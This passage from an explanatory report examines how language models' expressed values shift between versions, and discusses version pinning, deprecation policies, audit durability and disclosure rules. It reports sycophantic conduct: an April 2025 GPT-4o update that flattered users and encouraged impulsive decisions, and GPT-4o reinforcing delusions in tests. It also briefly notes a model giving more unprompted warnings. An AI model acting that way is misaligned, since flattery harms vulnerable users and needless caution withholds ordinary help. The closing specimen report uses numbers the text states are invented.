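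That figure probably overstates the effect, because the highest and lowest of five uncertain estimates will always differ somewhat. The ratio also becomes unstable when $\mu_B$ is near zero. On average, two settings differed by a factor of about 1.55. Some rankings still changed sharply. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

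Trhlik and colleagues do not separate a change in preference from a change in what the model predicts the user expects. A model that chooses differently for a Reddit post may be predicting what Reddit users would write, which is closer to steerability than to a change in its default answers. The distinction may not matter to someone who publishes the post, but it matters when comparing two versions of a model, because a shift found without a task could be larger, smaller or absent when the model writes a news article.

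### Combining observation with controlled tests

Observing real use can reveal changes that a survey would miss because nobody thought to ask about them. No WVS question would show that Opus 4.7 gives more unprompted warnings than Opus 4.6. Observation also shows how often a value comes up. A large shift in survey answers about filial duty may affect few conversations, while a slight increase in caution could affect millions.

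Observing real conversations can't fully separate the effect of a new version from differences in who uses it and why. A developer could solve much of this problem by assigning users to the old or new version at random. It could also send the same opening messages to both versions and compare the first replies. Sending identical messages works less well for long conversations, because what a user writes next depends on the previous reply.

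Real conversations can also supply material for controlled tests. Anthropic later used its list of 3,307 values found in such conversations to write scenarios in which a model must trade one value against another, and compared the responses of 12 models from several developers. Researchers could use the same scenarios to compare old and new versions of a model.

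## Whether developers should fix model versions or report value changes

Nobody can compare an old version with its successor unless the developer keeps the old one available, and users will learn the result only if someone publishes it. Developers could therefore respond to value shifts by keeping old versions available for pinning or by reporting how expressed values change with each release.

### How long an audit result lasts

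In Facchini's audit, models decide whether to fund start-ups and how much to invest. Facchini ran it three times, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and it covered models from five companies. Each test of a model on one start-up used 216 fictional founder profiles, 25 times each, and the whole study took 248,400 requests.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name a year later. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. In 2026, with identical prompts, the gap was €12,966. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and five weeks later it was 0.38.

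That fall could still be noise. It is statistically significant if each of the 5,400 answers in a round is treated as a separate observation, but not if each of the 36 founder names is, which is safer because answers about the same name are not independent. The evidence for a change is stronger when nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the university's country, are tested together ($p = 0.005$). The snapshot's overall pattern of preferences therefore probably changed, but the size of the change in any one preference is uncertain.

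Facchini could not tell whether this was version drift or product drift, since OpenAI could have silently put another model behind the name.

In the first well-known study of such changes, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in mathematics, code and answers to sensitive questions, and GPT-4 became less willing to answer opinion surveys. But Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), as cited by Facchini, tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managers' decisions and found early and late versions largely consistent.

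Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two snapshots, so a developer who had pinned the March version would have avoided the change. Pinning did not protect Facchini in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 also changed under a fixed name, with its preference for elite graduates growing from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. But the study had only one repeat, so it cannot show whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

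Replacing a model can change which decisions a preference affects as well as how strong it is. DeepSeek's older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities than other founders, and its successor was 33 points more likely. But among founders who received money, the gap between the two groups' amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

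All 16 tests on the original start-up, across every company and date, found some preference for elite graduates. Using a fixed model version would therefore not have protected a fund from this bias, and neither would switching models. Only the evidence about the bias's size and form went out of date. Facchini recommends using a fixed version where one exists, recording which model answered each request, and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change.

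### What developers promise about old versions

Pinning a model version works only while the developer keeps that version available. The table combines Facchini's October 2026 reading of company documents with OpenAI's and Google's current pages and Anthropic's current *Model deprecations* page.

| Company | Minimum notice before retirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
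| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 3.7 Flash: replaced on the day of the announcement |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months, ending 31 May 2026 |
| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed on 14 May 2026, length of notice unclear |

These minimums apply to generally available models, but developers can retire preview models sooner. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then redirected that model's name to version 3.1.

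OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised for the models in the table. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say why it shortened the notice for GPT-4.1. It did give the full six months for GPT-5, which it plans to shut down on 11 December 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only eight weeks old when Google began sending its requests to version 3.8.

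Customers cannot easily enforce these periods. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The promises are in online documentation, which the companies can edit.

People who use a chat product have even less control. According to its help pages, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, but developers can use it through the company's programming interface (API) until April 2027. Answers may also differ between the two. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudo-science with GPT-4o through both. Harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT. A researcher using a pinned API model may therefore be unable to reproduce what ChatGPT's users saw.

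### The arguments over pinning

#### Research and audits

Scientists need to be able to repeat a test. In June 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the model in Pourdavood's study of survey answers and advice, so nobody can now use the company's API to test the model on the questions the study left open. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative research among the drawbacks of retirement.

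Aliases make the problem worse. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and reported a complete reversal in behaviour. The endpoints in their study were aliases, so the result illustrates the risk of not pinning a model version.

Model updates can also make legally required audits out of date. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and an employer can rely on the result for up to a year. Every notice period in the table is shorter than a year, so a provider could replace the model a tool uses while the audit is still legally valid.

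If auditors tested more often, they would catch changes sooner but would not learn what caused them. If the old version is still available, a researcher can investigate the cause by running both versions on the same days with the same prompts. Even a few months of overlap is enough, but an automatic redirect to the new version on the day of the announcement leaves none.

#### People who rely on one version

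Users can also become attached to a version. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The updates were the removal of erotic role-play from the companion app Replika in February 2023 and the release of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health.

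A general worsening of opinion can't explain much of the 13-point rise in negative posts around the release of GPT-5. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models increased by about 0.12 percentage points a week between 2022 and 2025, or about half a point a month. But people who are upset are probably more likely to post, so the figures don't show what share of all users were upset. The study also measured words rather than clinical symptoms.

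Companies have done little to prepare users for these losses. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has deliberately designed how a relationship with a chatbot should end. A study of the #Keep4o campaign, in which users protested the loss of GPT-4o, suggests planned endings, such as optional access to the old version, according to The Decoder.

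People missed GPT-4o's warmth, but this is better evidence about personality than about cultural values. Users would notice the missing warmth within a few messages. They could easily overlook a shift in a model's advice about divorce, since each person might ask only once. Pinning the old version would protect them from that shift, but they would have no reason to ask for it unless they knew the advice had changed.

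#### Old faults

The warmth that users missed may have come with serious faults. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the ChatGPT interface, harmful behaviour was three times as intense in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. A developer that keeps such a version available continues to expose users to its faults, possibly including the people most at risk from them.

Newer versions can have worse faults, though. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this only because it still had the previous version, so the episode supports keeping old models at least as much as it supports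 replacing them.

Developers could reduce the risk by restricting access to old models. A researcher who studies delusions needs the old GPT-4o with its faults, but developers could provide it for research without also offering it to people in distress.

#### Cost and security

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 available models and seven recently retired ones. Bringing back those seven would increase the number available by about 39%, and the cost by roughly as much if it grows as Anthropic describes. The restored models might have few users. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of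 millions of users, however, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

Cost is a stronger argument against full public access than against preservation. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights do not help outsiders until someone runs them, but there are cheaper options than serving every model to everyone:

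- Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 3 available to paying users of its chat product, and to others through the API on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for other models.
- OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date. That suits a bank better than a university.
- Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who already used them, which saves capacity for newer models.

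Developers may also need to make changes without notice for security reasons. If someone discovers a way to get dangerous instructions from a pinned model, the developer can't reasonably wait six months to respond. The developer may be able to fix the problem without changing the weights. According to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A researcher would still need to know when and why the filter was added to interpret a later test.

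The case for keeping old versions available to researchers and auditors is strong, and restricting access to them would meet most of the objections. The case for giving every user permanent access is weaker, because it would cost much more and keep versions with known faults in use. Most people would probably use the default version anyway and would benefit more from a report of what had changed.

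### What developers publish now

Developers already publish a lot about how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution for Claude with a new version, which explains the values the company wants Claude to express and how Claude should weigh them when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose. Both documents help readers judge whether a change was intended, but neither measures the values a model actually expresses.

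In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flattering, even though its Model Spec discouraged flattery at the time. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards, OpenAI acknowledged that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

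Release notes now record many such updates, including changes to how long OpenAI's models reason, but they usually describe the changes in words. Readers cannot tell from a note that a model has become "warmer" whether it also agrees more often with a user's political opinions.

The measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany major releases, are mostly of safety and capability. System cards may also not cover smaller updates. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it described its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches".

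Political-bias tests come closer to measuring values. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Anthropic's test of paired political requests also produces scores that the company could compare across releases. Both tests measure the fairness of political answers, so neither would detect a shift in advice about caring for parents, for example. Anthropic's study of real conversations covers more values, but the company published it only after releasing the models.

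A model's scores are also hard to follow over time because developers keep changing the tests they report. Baack et al. (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 39% appeared in a single release.

#### Undated scores

A published score can also outlive the model it describes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, examined this with four families of open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave three successive generations of each family the same five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, with 200 questions per test and three forms of prompt. For each test and pair of generations, they calculated the change in the score:

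$$\text{SDR} = 100 \times (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

Here $s$ is the share of correct answers, so the result is in percentage points. The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.0 points. The researchers estimated that chance alone would have produced about 2.2. Declines made up 47.5% of the changes, so a newer generation did not reliably score better.

The overall average combines model families that changed by very different amounts. In the table of scores, the average change is 11.3 points for Qwen but only 3.7 for Mistral, which is not far above the estimate for chance. Some of the largest changes may also be weak evidence about a model's values. For example, the share of truthful answers fell from 51% to 25% between two Qwen generations, but a problem with the answer format could partly explain the drop.

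Fan and colleagues tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters, mostly using modified versions of the original tests. Their results therefore do not show how much scores change between versions of ChatGPT or Claude, or how cultural values change in any model. *The Moving Target* notes that model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, often give scores without the date of the test. The researchers recommend adding the exact version and the date, and repeating the test for each substantially new release. Their results still support this rule, which would take developers almost no effort to follow.

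### Whether the law requires a report

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US rules on the subject, as originally adopted, require developers to report changes in a model's expressed values.

Article 53 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including the results of evaluations. Developers must give this documentation to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. The Act's list of required contents does not mention cultural or political values. Article 72 requires companies that offer high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. A company that builds such a system on another developer's model must therefore monitor something that the developer can change. As Facchini understands it, the Act sets no notice period for those changes.

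In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, comes closest to requiring a release report. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified version, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to compare the model's values with those of the previous version.

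A federal executive order of July 2025 addressed values more directly, but only for models that government agencies buy. It called for ideological neutrality and allowed vendors to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A vendor could do that by describing the current model without mentioning the previous one. New York's Local Law 144 requires measuring bias in hiring tools, but not the cultural values a model expresses.

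Regulators could have developers report value changes in documents these rules already require. For example, California could add the changes to its mandatory report, and the EU could add them to the documentation under Article 53.

### Objections to publishing value changes

One objection to reporting value changes is that noisy scores would mislead people. The same data can lead to conflicting conclusions. In the audit of GPT-4.1, the fall was significant under one way of counting the answers but not under the other.

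Developers can prevent much of this by choosing the analysis before they see the results. They can also publish the uncertainty and a noise test with each shift. Readers and journalists may still ignore these details, just as news reports that ChatGPT was moving to the right omitted the size of the shift. But outsiders test models and publish their results whether or not developers do, usually without knowing what changed in the update. A careful report from the developer would give the public something to check those results against.

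A second concern is that developers would train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. A model could then give bland answers to the survey and one-sided answers elsewhere. Keeping some questions private helps, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. An independent auditor could hold the private questions and publish them after the comparison.

Auditors also do not need to keep the same private questions forever. When both versions are available, an auditor can write new questions for each comparison and put them to both. Following a trend over ten releases is harder because it requires either some questions that stay the same or access to the earlier versions, which is another reason to preserve those versions.

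The hardest objection to reporting value changes is that there is no neutral baseline. People disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion would be, so a developer that published a "bias score" would be taking a side. Reporting the change from the old version to the new one partly avoids this problem. The developer can state that acceptance of abortion rose by half a point without implying that either version was right.

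Choosing the questions still involves judgement. A survey with ten questions about individual freedom and one about duty to parents would miss many important changes in societies where family obligations are central. Labels such as "progressive" or "balanced" would also reintroduce the disputed baseline. Developers would do better to report the answers to each question in that question's own terms and to have people from several countries help choose the questions. These steps would let readers see which choices the developer had made, though they would not make the report neutral.

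### A specimen report

The report below follows these recommendations. The models and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Snapshots example-4.1-2026-03-02 (old) and example-4.2-2026-11-09 (new) |
| Test dates | 12 to 16 November 2026, with both versions tested each day |
| System prompt | None. The chat product's prompt also changed, and the appendix contains both versions of it |
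| Settings | Default randomness and reasoning time |
| Languages | English, Arabic, Hindi and Spanish |
| Questions | 40 questions on eight topics, with 20 wordings each and the answer options in both orders. An outside auditor wrote 20 of the questions and kept them private until the test |
| Number of requests | 12,800 for the survey and 900 for the advice check |
| Noise test | Two halves of the old version's answers, with different wordings, differed by no more than 0.2 points on any topic |
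| Smallest meaningful shift | 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, chosen before the test |
| Suspected cause | New preference data on health questions, mostly in English. The company did not test its effect separately. The base model did not change |
| Advice check | For 300 English requests about an unplanned pregnancy, the two versions made different main recommendations in 4% of cases. Two samples from the old version differed in 3% |

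The results would cover all eight topics in all four languages. The next table shows four of those 32 results. Averages include only prompts that both versions answered. A higher score means more acceptance or importance.

| Topic and language | Old | New | Shift, with 95% interval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of abortion, English | 6.1 | 6.9 | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | 18% → 7% |
| Acceptance of abortion, Hindi | 4.7 | 4.8 | +0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | 31% → 29% |
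| Duty to ageing parents, Arabic | 7.9 | 7.4 | −0.5 (−0.9 to −0.1) | 9% → 12% |
| Importance of religion, English | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 4% → 4% |

The English result on abortion is a clear value shift, because the whole interval is above 0.3. The fall in refusals can't explain it, since the averages leave out prompts that either version refused. But the advice check suggests that the shift made little difference to the advice people got about a pregnancy. Reporting only the survey result would have made the update look more important than it probably was.

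The company can fairly report no meaningful change on religion, because the whole interval lies within 0.3 points of zero. The shift on abortion in Hindi is also small, but its interval is too wide to support the same conclusion. The results also don't show that the update affected English and Hindi differently on abortion. The English shift is 0.7 points larger, but the interval for that difference is about −0.1 to 1.5, which includes zero.

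The Arabic result needs a second test because its interval only just excludes zero, and one or two of the 32 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if nothing had changed. The company could repeat the question with new wordings before anyone draws conclusions about the values the model expresses on family duty.

The example's entry on the cause is deliberately cautious. OpenAI found that several changes in its April 2025 update had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more flattering together. To confirm that the health data caused the shift in the example, the developer would have to train another copy of the model without that data. If that is too expensive, the developer can still list what it changed and say that it only suspects the cause.

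The specimen also describes the model without the chat product's system prompt. To learn what users of that product would see, the company should repeat the survey with the old and new system prompts.

A report like this would not be expensive compared with the research it draws on. The survey and advice check need 13,700 requests, less than 6% of the number Facchini made. Translating the questions and having native speakers check them would probably cost more than running the models.
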